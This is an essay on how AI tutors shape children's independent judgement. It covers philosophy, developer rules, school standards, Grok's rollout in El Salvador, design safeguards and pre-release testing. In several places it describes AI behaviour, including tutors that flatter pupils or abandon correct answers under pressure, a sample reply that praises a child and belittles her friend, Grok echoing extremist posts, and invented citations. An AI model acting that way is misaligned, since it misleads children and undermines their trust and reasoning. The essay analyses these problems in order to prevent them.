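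On this view, a teacher can indoctrinate a child with a true belief, such as that hitting is wrong. A teacher who says that only bad children ask why it is wrong is indoctrinating, while one who says that hitting hurts people and welcomes questions is teaching.

Definitions of indoctrination based on intention fit AI tutors badly, because a model may slant thousands of answers without anyone intending it. Definitions based on results fit better, but there are hardly any long-term studies of how tutors affect children's opinions. For now, examining a tutor's methods is more practical. An evaluator could check whether the tutor gives reasons, describes opposing views fairly, accepts challenges and points pupils to other sources.

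The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 1976, when Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education. The court allowed the lessons but ruled that schools must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and must not indoctrinate pupils against their parents' convictions. A government could adopt the same test for AI tutors. Evaluators would need to examine many answers, because omissions are hard to spot in a single one.

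### Relying on others without giving up independence

Relying on a tutor doesn't in itself make a child less independent. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think that somebody else has the evidence. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, who had to rely on each other's work.

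By the same argument, the girl can know that the war began in 1914 without searching the archives, provided she has good reasons to trust her source. She should also notice if those reasons stop applying. This fits with epistemic independence, which includes choosing whom to rely on.

AI tutors complicate Hardwig's argument because a model can give a factual answer that no expert has checked. A pupil's reasons for trusting it must therefore come partly from elsewhere, such as accuracy tests, a teacher's experience or sources she can open. A ten-year-old can't gather most of this evidence alone.

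*Personalized Learning with AI Tutors* (Tanchuk and Taylor, 2025) argues that responsibility for trust should be shared, including a duty to work together to improve the conditions in which people learn. It proposes five criteria for judging people, tools and institutions. The questions in the table are one way to apply those criteria to an AI tutor.

| Criterion | A question that a school could ask |
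|---|---|
| Epistemic motivation | Does the company gain more when pupils learn or when they stay online? |
| Epistemic inclusivity | Whose knowledge and experience do the tutor's answers leave out? |
| Epistemic accountability | Who must correct a false or slanted answer? |
| Epistemic accuracy | How often is the tutor wrong in this subject and at this level? |
| Reciprocal epistemic transparency | Can pupils see the tutor's instructions and what it stores about them? |

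A school is much better placed than a pupil to ask these questions, and it could refuse to buy a product if the company won't answer. But no school does this for a child who uses a general chatbot at home.

A child loses more by relying on a tutor for a moral verdict than for a date. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that morality requires understanding why an action is right or wrong, and that people don't gain this understanding by accepting someone else's conclusion. If the girl believes that her ancestor was right only because the tutor said so, she can't explain why he was right or apply the reasons to another war. She can still rely on the tutor for facts about his trial.

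In *The calculator analogy*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues divide learning with a tool into three stages: giving it an input, letting it transform that input, and interpreting and checking the output. A calculator does only the transformation, so a pupil splitting a bill must still decide which numbers to enter and what the result means. A language model can do all three, and can even suggest what to ask. They argue that learners must keep some responsibility for at least one of these stages.

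They also report that decades of research found no general loss of maths skills from calculators, which worked best when teachers built lessons around them. This is only mildly reassuring about AI tutors, which, unlike calculators, can frame a moral question or give a verdict. The girl could keep the most important part of the work by asking her own question, using the tutor to find facts, and weighing them herself or with her family.

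### What developers have published

In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith warn that AI can weaken people's thinking through manipulation and unhealthy dependence. They consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that would upset the person if they found out.

The document accepts that people can depend on an AI much as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as their trust responds to how reliable it is, which is close to calibrated trust. It also approves of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". This standard is harder to apply to children, because a ten-year-old may be delighted that a tutor finished her essay and regret it at sixteen. The document also describes treating users as "intelligent adults", which does not fit a child.

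On political topics, Claude should by default use neutral terms, give balanced information and keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself. But operators can change these defaults within limits, so a school with a religious or political mission could probably have a tutor that favours its views. Claude should also weigh protecting users' independent thinking against other aims, since the absolute prohibitions, on things like helping with biological weapons, don't cover it.

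OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI committed to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being transparent. In its March 2026 account, the company lists these principles among the rules that users and developers can't override.

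None of the four commitments concerns moral or political opinions. The announcement focuses on dangers such as self-harm, sexual roleplay and secrecy about unsafe behaviour. It does quote the American Psychological Association, which wants adults to discuss AI with young people in ways that encourage independent thinking.

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least twice since then. An August update clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October, which organises the document around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The revision also added guidance on memory and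 personalisation (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. For the girl's question, this favours a tutor raising considerations over telling her what she would think if she were wiser.

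Like Anthropic, OpenAI lets operators change a good deal about how its models behave. In March, OpenAI wrote that users and developers can steer a model's "point-of-view" within safety limits, and that explicit instructions can override its defaults on objectivity. The company promised never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover a tutor that another company builds on its model. Mowshowitz found that the October revision left the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged.

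For one update to its rules, OpenAI collected the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, but a group of employees from across the company approves the final text. Parents can criticise these rules because they are published, but have no power to change them. Both companies also admit that their models don't always follow their rules.

### What public authorities require

England has some of the most detailed standards for AI in schools. The Department for Education first published them in January 2025 as *Generative AI* (2025). A year later, it added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

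The current version, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), says a tutor should ask for a pupil's attempt before showing a full solution. It shouldn't flatter pupils, express unjustified confidence or pressure them to conform. It should also avoid human-like characters and phrases such as "I think", except in short roleplay exercises.

These standards deal with how a tutor influences pupils, but they don't specify which moral or political views it may convey. They could even make an opinion harder to recognise. The rule against first-person statements prohibits "I think he was wrong to refuse" but allows "He was wrong to refuse", which sounds more like a fact. The standard on unjustified confidence might cover this, but only if an evaluator thinks a moral verdict can be overconfident.

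Parents also have more control over how companies use their child's work than over the tutor's answers. The Department for Education expects companies to get a parent's permission before using a child's original work to train a model, but sets no similar rule for the values the tutor conveys. English education law partly addresses this by barring state schools from promoting partisan political views and requiring them to present opposing political views in a balanced way. It seems reasonable to apply those duties to the tutors schools provide, though not to a chatbot a child uses at home.

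The government did consult some of the people affected. *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides about the standards, lists interviews with experts, a meeting with technology companies and discussions with more than 1,000 pupils. The standards may also become clearer, because the University of Oxford, in its *Call for Submissions*, asks for imagined examples of how they work in practice. An example about a disputed moral question would be useful.

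UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, issued the third version of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. It sets ten requirements for governments and companies, including supporting children's development and involving them in decisions about AI. The guidance builds on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so it can support a child's claim to freedom of thought, but nobody can be fined for ignoring it.

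Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way that seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that urged children to do something dangerous could fall under this ban. A tutor that gradually made pupils more sympathetic to one political party probably wouldn't, because significant harm would be hard to prove.

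The Act also treats some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, even when the purpose is to guide their next lessons. A tutor that marks answers and then chooses exercises could qualify, while a chatbot that only explains things probably wouldn't. Companies that make high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The duties might expose biased marking, but they don't specify which values a tutor should teach.

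### Grok in El Salvador's schools

In December 2025, El Salvador's government and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, announced a plan to bring personalised tutoring with xAI's Grok model to more than a million pupils. The tutoring was to reach over 5,000 public schools within two years.

A teacher who slants a lesson may influence a class of 30. A slanted instruction to an AI tutor used by a million pupils would reach the equivalent of about 33,000 such classes. Individual teachers' mistakes would partly cancel out because they would lean in different directions, but a mistake in a shared tutor wouldn't.

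A company can quickly change what a model says about right and wrong by changing its instructions, without training a new model. This happened in July 2025, when the version of Grok on Musk's social network X praised Adolf Hitler. Its developer apologised and said an update with outdated instructions had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. That version wasn't a school tutor, and a tutor for children should have stricter controls.

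In October 2025, the government banned gender-inclusive language in public schools. If it controls Grok's instructions, it could require the tutor to avoid such language and correct pupils who use it. If xAI controls them instead, a foreign company could overrule an elected government on what its schools teach. Parents who disagree with both would have little influence.

Feinberg's view would rule out any instruction that kept pupils from learning that people disagree about gender. Galston's would let parents object or withdraw their child. Gutmann's would give the elected government a large say but not let it suppress discussion of rival views. A tutor that teaches reasoning would explain the dispute and leave older pupils to judge it. These positions differ on who should have the final say, but all are hard to apply if parents, pupils and voters can't find out the tutor's instructions.

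A contract could address that problem without settling the philosophical dispute. It could require the government and xAI to publish the tutor's instructions and every later change to them, and to let independent researchers test its answers to a fixed set of disputed questions before each update. It could also let parents and pupils report slanted answers to a body that neither the company nor the education ministry controls. The government could still make the tutor reflect its own values, but Salvadoran families could see that it had, and teachers could discuss the missing views in class.

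## Which design choices protect a child's independent judgement?

An AI tutor that gives hints instead of answers can prevent the loss of learning that comes from copying. A practical lesson about AI can help teenagers judge a chatbot's answers more accurately, at least two days later. The evidence for most other safeguards is indirect, because it comes from adults, from children listening to people rather than AI, or from what children say they want.

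The table compares nine design choices. It also includes lessons about AI, which a school can combine with any tutor. "Direct" means researchers tried the safeguard with pupils and an AI and measured the outcome in brackets.

| Safeguard | Risk it addresses | Closest evidence comes from | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an attempt first | Copying answers | Pupils aged about 11–17 | Direct (maths scores), combined with other features |
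| Help that fades | Overdependence | Students learning from worked examples | Inference |
| Doubt only where it is real | Believing confident errors | Mostly adults, and children judging people | Inference |
| Visible sources | Accepting claims unchecked | Children judging labels and websites | Inference |
| Plain correction of errors | Keeping a false belief | 4- to 7-year-olds with a robot, and university students | Inference |
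| Transparent style | Emotional reliance | 11- to 15-year-olds reading conversations | Direct (feeling close), inference for reliance |
| Several viewpoints | Value influence | Adults in groups, and preschoolers hearing two speakers | Inference |
| Referral to people | Losing other sources of advice | Children choosing whom to ask | Inference |
| Adults taking part | Errors that a child misses | Secondary pupils with trained tutors | Direct (maths scores), inference for parents |
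| Lessons about AI | Trusting wrong answers | Pupils aged 13–15 and 18–19 | Direct (judging answers), mixed results |

### Asking for an attempt first

A pupil who copies a solution gets little practice and has no answer of her own to compare it with. If she asks for the answer to 2/3 + 1/4, the tutor can ask how she would start and then help only with the step where she gets stuck. In the Turkish maths trial, pupils whose tutor worked this way avoided the loss of marks, though the tutor's other features may have helped too.

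Attempting a problem first may also help a child judge the AI's answer. In the puzzle game that Dangol and colleagues built for 6- to 11-year-olds, children solve a puzzle themselves, then see the AI's solution and its explanation. A child who has already found the pattern can check the AI's solution against it. But the researchers did not compare these children with a group that saw the AI's solution first, so this benefit is an inference.

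Making pupils wait for help is different from asking them for an attempt first, and it can backfire. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that university students who had an AI tutor throughout did clearly better on a test than students with no tutor, but those who had to read alone for the first ten minutes did not. When the students who had waited got the tutor, they sent it a burst of long messages, which the researchers think disrupted their learning. A tutor that asks for an attempt can avoid this by responding to whatever the pupil offers, even if it is only "I don't understand the question".

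Guided help also takes time. In the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, pupils with the AI tutor completed about one fewer question in their first exercise. A sycophantic tutor may also agree with a pupil's wrong attempt, so developers who require an attempt before giving help should check that the tutor still rejects wrong ones.

### Help that fades

To keep a pupil from becoming dependent on it, a tutor can withdraw its help one step at a time. For 2/3 + 1/4, it might convert the fractions to 8/12 and 3/12 and leave the pupil to add them. It would then give only the common denominator in the next problem and no help in the third.

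*Scaffold Write Debug* (2026), a paper on teaching university students to write proofs, cites a 2003 finding by Atkinson and colleagues that gradually removing worked steps, while asking students to explain the steps, can help them move towards solving problems alone. The paper warns that if the steps are not gradually removed, students may learn only to fill in a structure someone else has built. We can only infer that the same would hold for a ten-year-old using an AI tutor.

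Withdrawing help at the right time is difficult. If help ends too soon, the pupil fails and may give up, and if it continues too long, she may stop trying without it. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) points out that a chatbot supports a learner simply by adapting each reply to the last message, which makes it hard to tell when to withdraw help. A pupil can look independent because the tutor keeps rephrasing the question until the answer is obvious. When the tutor does withdraw help, she can get it from a general chatbot in another window.

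### Doubt, sources and corrections

A tutor should express doubt only where it has a reason to, because a child can't use a warning attached to every answer. *Supporting learners' use of imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed, and the researchers concluded that expressions of doubt need to be more credible.

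One way to make a tutor's expressions of doubt more credible is to ask the model the same question several times and have the tutor say it is unsure where the answers disagree. This would miss any error that the model makes every time. Younger children may also need an adult to explain what the doubt means.

Showing sources gives a child a way to check a tutor's claims. If a tutor says that octopuses have three hearts, it could show the supporting sentence from an encyclopedia, with a link. Some of the older pupils Ozturk and colleagues interviewed said they would trust a chatbot more if it drew on a textbook or cited sources they could check. These opinions about trust are not evidence that pupils check the sources.

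A citation can also make a false claim more convincing. Dangol and colleagues describe students who trusted a list of scientific papers that an AI had invented, because the titles and dates looked plausible. Young readers may be especially vulnerable. *Children's detection of online misinformation* (Shtulman, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which children saw an animal that looked mostly like a bird and partly like a fish. They accepted that it was a fish if it was labelled as one in writing, but not if somebody only told them so. In other research the paper describes, children searching for information avoided websites with typing errors but were largely indifferent to one that called seals "bright green mammals".

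A tutor should check that a source exists and supports the claim before citing it. Showing the relevant sentence beside the link would also help, because few ten-year-olds will search a long article for it.

As the word game with robots suggested, a tutor should correct its mistakes, not just apologise for them. For example, it could write, "I said 7 × 8 is 54. It's 56, so your total should be 2 higher."

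This safeguard backfires if the tutor changes right answers whenever a pupil objects. Some of the 63 university students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* looked for errors by asking the model again, but that works badly with an agreeable chatbot. Some participants in the study by Bo and colleagues said that repeatedly asking "are you sure?" was futile because the answers only became more sycophantic. A tutor should therefore give its reason for changing an answer, such as a misread minus sign, and keep the answer if it has no such reason.

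### A transparent style

A tutor with a transparent style can be kind without claiming to have feelings. If a pupil says that nobody sat with her at lunch, it might reply that this sounds lonely, say that it is a program and can't be a friend, and ask who she would like to sit with tomorrow. In the experiment on chatbot styles, 11- to 15-year-olds felt less close to a chatbot that spoke this way, but the researchers didn't measure emotional reliance.

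*The Anatomy of "Sticky Chats"*, a 2026 conference poster, identifies five other patterns that developers might remove because they may prolong children's conversations with AI characters without encouraging reflection. They include simulated friendship, false promises and "pseudo-praise". The poster draws on transcripts from 30 families with children aged five to eight. Finding these patterns in transcripts doesn't show that they kept children talking longer or harmed them, but it is a reason to test them.

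Şahin, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggests reminding children at reasonable intervals that they are using a "tool", but cites a 2026 paper by Laestadius and Campos-Castillo as a contrasting view. A reminder could hurt a lonely child who has just confided in a chatbot, because the child may take it as another rejection. A reminder at the start, or one that comes with help finding a person to talk to, seems less likely to hurt.

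### Several viewpoints on a contested question

A tutor that gives only one side of a dispute may lead a child to think that no reasonable person disagrees. Suppose an eleven-year-old tells her tutor that she thinks zoos are good because they save animals, but that her friend calls them cruel. She asks who is right.

A bad reply would be: "You're absolutely right! Zoos definitely save animals from extinction. Your friend just doesn't know the facts. I'm proud of you for caring so much, and I'm always here to talk."

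A better reply would be: "Zoos have helped save some species. The Arabian oryx died out in the wild, and people brought it back using animals bred in captivity. But many zoo animals belong to species that aren't endangered, and some animals cope badly in enclosures. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether saving a species makes it fair to keep an animal in a zoo. What reason does your friend give? You could ask her, and ask your teacher or a parent what they think."

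The better reply confirms the true part of the girl's claim without declaring her the winner. It replaces "definitely" with "some species", gives an example she can look up, and adds facts supporting her friend's side that the bad reply left out. The sentence about people who accept the same facts shows her that more research on breeding programmes won't settle the question, because part of the dispute is about what humans owe to animals.

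The other changes affect her relationships. The bad reply insults a friend whose argument the tutor hasn't heard, while the better one asks what the argument is. The better reply also doesn't claim to be proud or promise to always be there. It ends by sending her to other people, who can argue with her and may know things about her or the local zoo that the tutor doesn't.

The case for having a tutor present both sides is an inference from experiments in which hearing another person disagree helped adults and preschoolers resist a wrong answer. But when one tutor presents both sides, it chooses which arguments to include and how strong to make them, so a child may not treat the second viewpoint as a real challenge to the first.

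A weak reader may also struggle to follow the longer reply and remember only the oryx. For a seven-year-old, one reason on each side and a suggestion to ask someone at home might be enough. The approach suits only questions on which people can reasonably disagree.

### Referral to people, and adults taking part

Referring a child to other sources is meant to keep the tutor from becoming the only one she consults. One student in Bo and colleagues' study of machine-learning beginners had stopped talking to teaching assistants and professors, because the student would be asking them "pretty much the same question that I ask ChatGPT". If a child did the same, her teachers might not notice that she was struggling.

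Referral may matter most for questions about other people, which the children in Uppsala mostly brought to ChatGPT. If a child asks why a classmate keeps staring, the tutor could suggest one or two explanations, say that it doesn't know the classmate, and help her ask a teacher who does.

A vague instruction to "talk to a trusted adult" could end the conversation without getting a child any help. Sending her back to a parent she fears could be dangerous, so the tutor needs to suggest other sources of help, such as a school counsellor or a helpline. But if the tutor referred every small question to an adult, children would learn to ignore the suggestion.

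The best evidence for adult involvement comes from the British trial of 165 pupils in which expert tutors checked an AI's messages before pupils saw them (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no editing, according to Stanford's *Research Notes*. Some of the edits to the other messages may have been about style, but a child alone with the model would have seen all of them unchanged.

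Few parents could check every message, and many don't know enough maths or history to catch a subtle error, but they can still show their children how to check. An article in Scientific American advises parents to say so when an AI summary looks suspicious and to describe how they compare it with other sources. The experiments with preschoolers suggest that this should work better than sitting silently nearby. The small brain-imaging study that included a parent didn't test whether the parent's presence improved children's judgement.

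Adults can also make things worse. Adults in the robot word game were slow to give up on a faulty partner, so a parent might reassure a child who was right to be suspicious. A teenager who knows that a parent reads every message may switch to a chatbot the parent can't see.

### What children choose when they design a chatbot

Companies could let pupils adjust these safeguards themselves, but a September 2026 study by Ozturk and colleagues suggests that many younger pupils would not choose the most protective settings. In three workshops, 115 pupils built 119 chatbots. Seventy-six pupils aged 7 to 9 took part in a three-week school programme, 24 aged 10 to 13 in a two-day camp, and 15 aged 14 to 18 in a six-week online course.

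Pupils wrote their chatbot's purpose, personality and rules. They also used four sliders, each from 1 to 3, to set how confident it sounded, how openly it explained its limits and reasoning, how formal it was and how firmly it stood by an answer. They then tested it, had classmates test it and made revisions. The version for older pupils had a confidence bar, separate from the confidence slider, to show them that a chatbot's tone might not match the model's confidence level. Older pupils could also send a reply to another model for checking.

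The youngest pupils, who had made their chatbots the most confident, also made them the least open about their limits, with an average setting of 2.18, compared with 2.28 for the middle group and 2.59 for the oldest. None of the oldest pupils chose the lowest openness setting. Again, these differences may come from the age groups' different workshops. The 23 pupils who built both a schoolwork chatbot and a hobby chatbot made the schoolwork one more open (2.52 against 2.20) and more formal, so some pupils recognised that a tutor has more reason than a game character to explain its limits.

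The researchers also asked the two older groups what makes a chatbot trustworthy. They sorted the answers into seven themes: how the chatbot responds, what rules it follows, where its information comes from, its personality, its purpose, how far users can test it, and how it handles mistakes. Pupils usually mentioned several. One teenager would upload physics textbooks, restrict the chatbot to physics and compare different models. Several pupils thought a rude chatbot was less trustworthy, although rudeness is a poor guide to accuracy.

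For some pupils, a trustworthy chatbot was one that worked as planned. Of 34 hobby chatbots that the 10- to 13-year-olds built, five were designed to give wrong answers and five gave nonsense. The pupil who had made both a "false GPT" and a "science GPT" called them "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". So a survey that asks children whether they trust a chatbot may not show whether they believe its answers.

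The youngest pupils didn't give interviews, but a teacher reported that her class distrusted a character because he had eaten somebody's whole picnic. The children were judging his behaviour in a story, which has little to do with whether he would explain photosynthesis correctly.

The workshop may have taught pupils that good instructions prevent mistakes, which isn't true of ordinary chatbots. To let pupils encounter errors, the program secretly rewrote some replies so that they were fluent but wrong. It did this when it rated a pupil's instructions as unclear, too loose or incoherent, and stopped when the instructions improved. One pupil added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and said that this "helped a lot", but the improvement may have come from the program switching off its planted errors.

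After the workshops, the older two groups said they knew much more about AI errors and were more confident about building trustworthy chatbots. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers asked pupils what they thought they could do without testing whether they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The chatbots often did not behave as designed. An AI judge found that only 45% of 1,568 messages from 61 of the older pupils' chatbots adequately served the chatbot's stated purpose. A setting labelled "honest about limits" may therefore not make a tutor honest about its limits.

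In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same group of 7- to 9-year-olds, who used AI to give their own toys a voice. When a toy didn't behave as expected, the children usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again, though few went back to change its settings. This shows that young children can challenge an AI. These children may have felt unusually free to do so because they had designed the toys and knew what the toys were supposed to be like.

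### Better judgement or just less trust?

A lesson on AI's mistakes can make pupils reject more wrong answers simply by making them reject more answers overall. To find out whether pupils' trust is better calibrated, researchers need to give them both right and wrong answers and check whether the lesson widens the gap between how often they accept each kind.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a question would get a useful answer, asked it, judged the reply and tried again if necessary.

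Two days later, the pupils who had taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Another group did the same without the workshop. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important details, which made a poor answer likely. Pupils could use the suggested question or write their own.

Those who attended the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. When they used a vague question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

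This is the best evidence here that a lesson can improve children's judgement of AI, but it has limits. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the 76 pupils who took the workshop may have differed from the 40 who didn't. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues didn't test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources or noticed flattery, and two days is too short to show a lasting habit.

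A shorter lesson was less useful. Puppart and Aru randomly assigned their 36 Estonian pupils, aged 18 and 19, to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text. Those who read it accepted slightly fewer wrong suggestions than the others, though this could be due to chance, but they rejected nearly twice as many right ones.

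Shtulman and colleagues found a similar problem with news stories. In 2023, they showed 135 American children aged 4 to 12 real and fake stories that had circulated online, including a true one about a walrus sinking boats in Norway. Halfway through, an experimenter spent about five minutes teaching the children to question either a story's content or its source. Afterwards, the children believed fewer of the fake stories, but also fewer of the real ones.

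| Lesson and measure | Accepted good information | Accepted bad information | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour workshop: suggested questions, without it | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| Two-hour workshop: suggested questions, with it | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| Text about ChatGPT: maths answers, without it | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Text about ChatGPT: maths answers, with it | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
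| Training on news: stories believed, before | 49% | 30% | 19 points |
| Training on news: stories believed, after | 41% | 21% | 20 points |

Only the workshop widened the gap noticeably. That change could be due to chance, but pupils also got better at judging the chatbot's answers, which is stronger evidence that their trust became better calibrated. The text about ChatGPT narrowed the gap, and the training on news left it almost unchanged, so both mainly made people less trusting.

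The workshop may have worked better because pupils practised responding to poor answers, but it also lasted much longer and involved a different task. Background knowledge probably matters too. Adults who had the training on news sources became better at recognising both real and fake stories, perhaps because they already knew which organisations employ professional reporters.

Students who distrust an AI that is usually right can miss correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) studied students answering quiz questions with ChatGPT. In 14.6% of cases, they ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly, while in only about 4% they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. A parent who tells a child that AI is "often wrong" could therefore make the child's homework worse. Showing the child which kinds of question AI gets wrong, and how to check those answers, would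 be more useful.

*Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* reports that children checked new claims more carefully after seeing errors they could detect, so it may be good to start with obvious mistakes. For example, a teacher could plant a ridiculous claim about the school in a tutor's answer, let the class find it, and then move on to subtler errors. The teacher would need to reveal every planted error before the lesson ended, or some pupils might go home believing one.

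### Tests before release

Developers can check many of these safeguards before children use a tutor, but they need to test whole conversations, because a tutor might ask a child to attempt a problem in its first reply but give away the answer in its tenth. *EduWild* (2026) analysed 900 conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up. The chatbots failed to follow the teachers' procedures and limits more often than they gave incorrect content. In a study where 200 people played learners, adding a control system cut the failures it targeted by 65%.

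A developer could test corrections by inserting a false statement into one of the tutor's earlier messages and checking whether the tutor corrects it when it becomes relevant. Researchers could test children's judgement by planting errors in a supervised session, counting how many the children catch and how many correct statements they wrongly reject, and then explaining every error. Both counts are needed to tell whether a warning helps children spot errors or only makes them doubt more of what the tutor says.

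A small test can miss a serious problem. If a tutor makes no mistakes in 100 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a child who asked ten questions a day would get about two wrong answers a week. With no mistakes in 1,000 trials, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%. These limits apply only if the test questions resemble the ones children ask.

To test a tutor for sycophancy, the developer should compare its responses to the same question when a simulated pupil suggests no answer, the right answer or a wrong one. The pupil should then insist. The test should also include pupils who doubt a correct answer. Children's real messages would make better test material than an adult's imitation of them.

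For value questions, the developer could ask the tutor "Was the strike fair?" many times with no pupil profile and many times with each of several invented profiles. The repeats are needed because a model's answers vary even when the question and profile stay the same. Suppose the workers' reasons come first in 20 of 50 answers without a profile and in 35 of 50 answers for a pupil whose mother belongs to a union. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce a gap of 5 answers. Raters who don't know which profile was used should also record which reasons each answer omits, because leaving out an argument may be unacceptable even though using simpler words for a younger pupil is fine.

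None of these checks shows whether pupils can manage without the tutor. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) offers a way to test this. The study randomly assigned 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the AI did worse on these and were less persistent.

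That test took place in a single session. A tutor's developer should repeat it several weeks after pupils stop using the product, with a comparison group that had ordinary lessons. The test should ask pupils to check unfamiliar claims as well as do schoolwork. The developer would need about 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,600 for a loss of 0.1. Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils would require larger groups.

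A company can rerun the automated checks before every update, but a delayed test takes months, and pupils may be using a different model by the time the results arrive.
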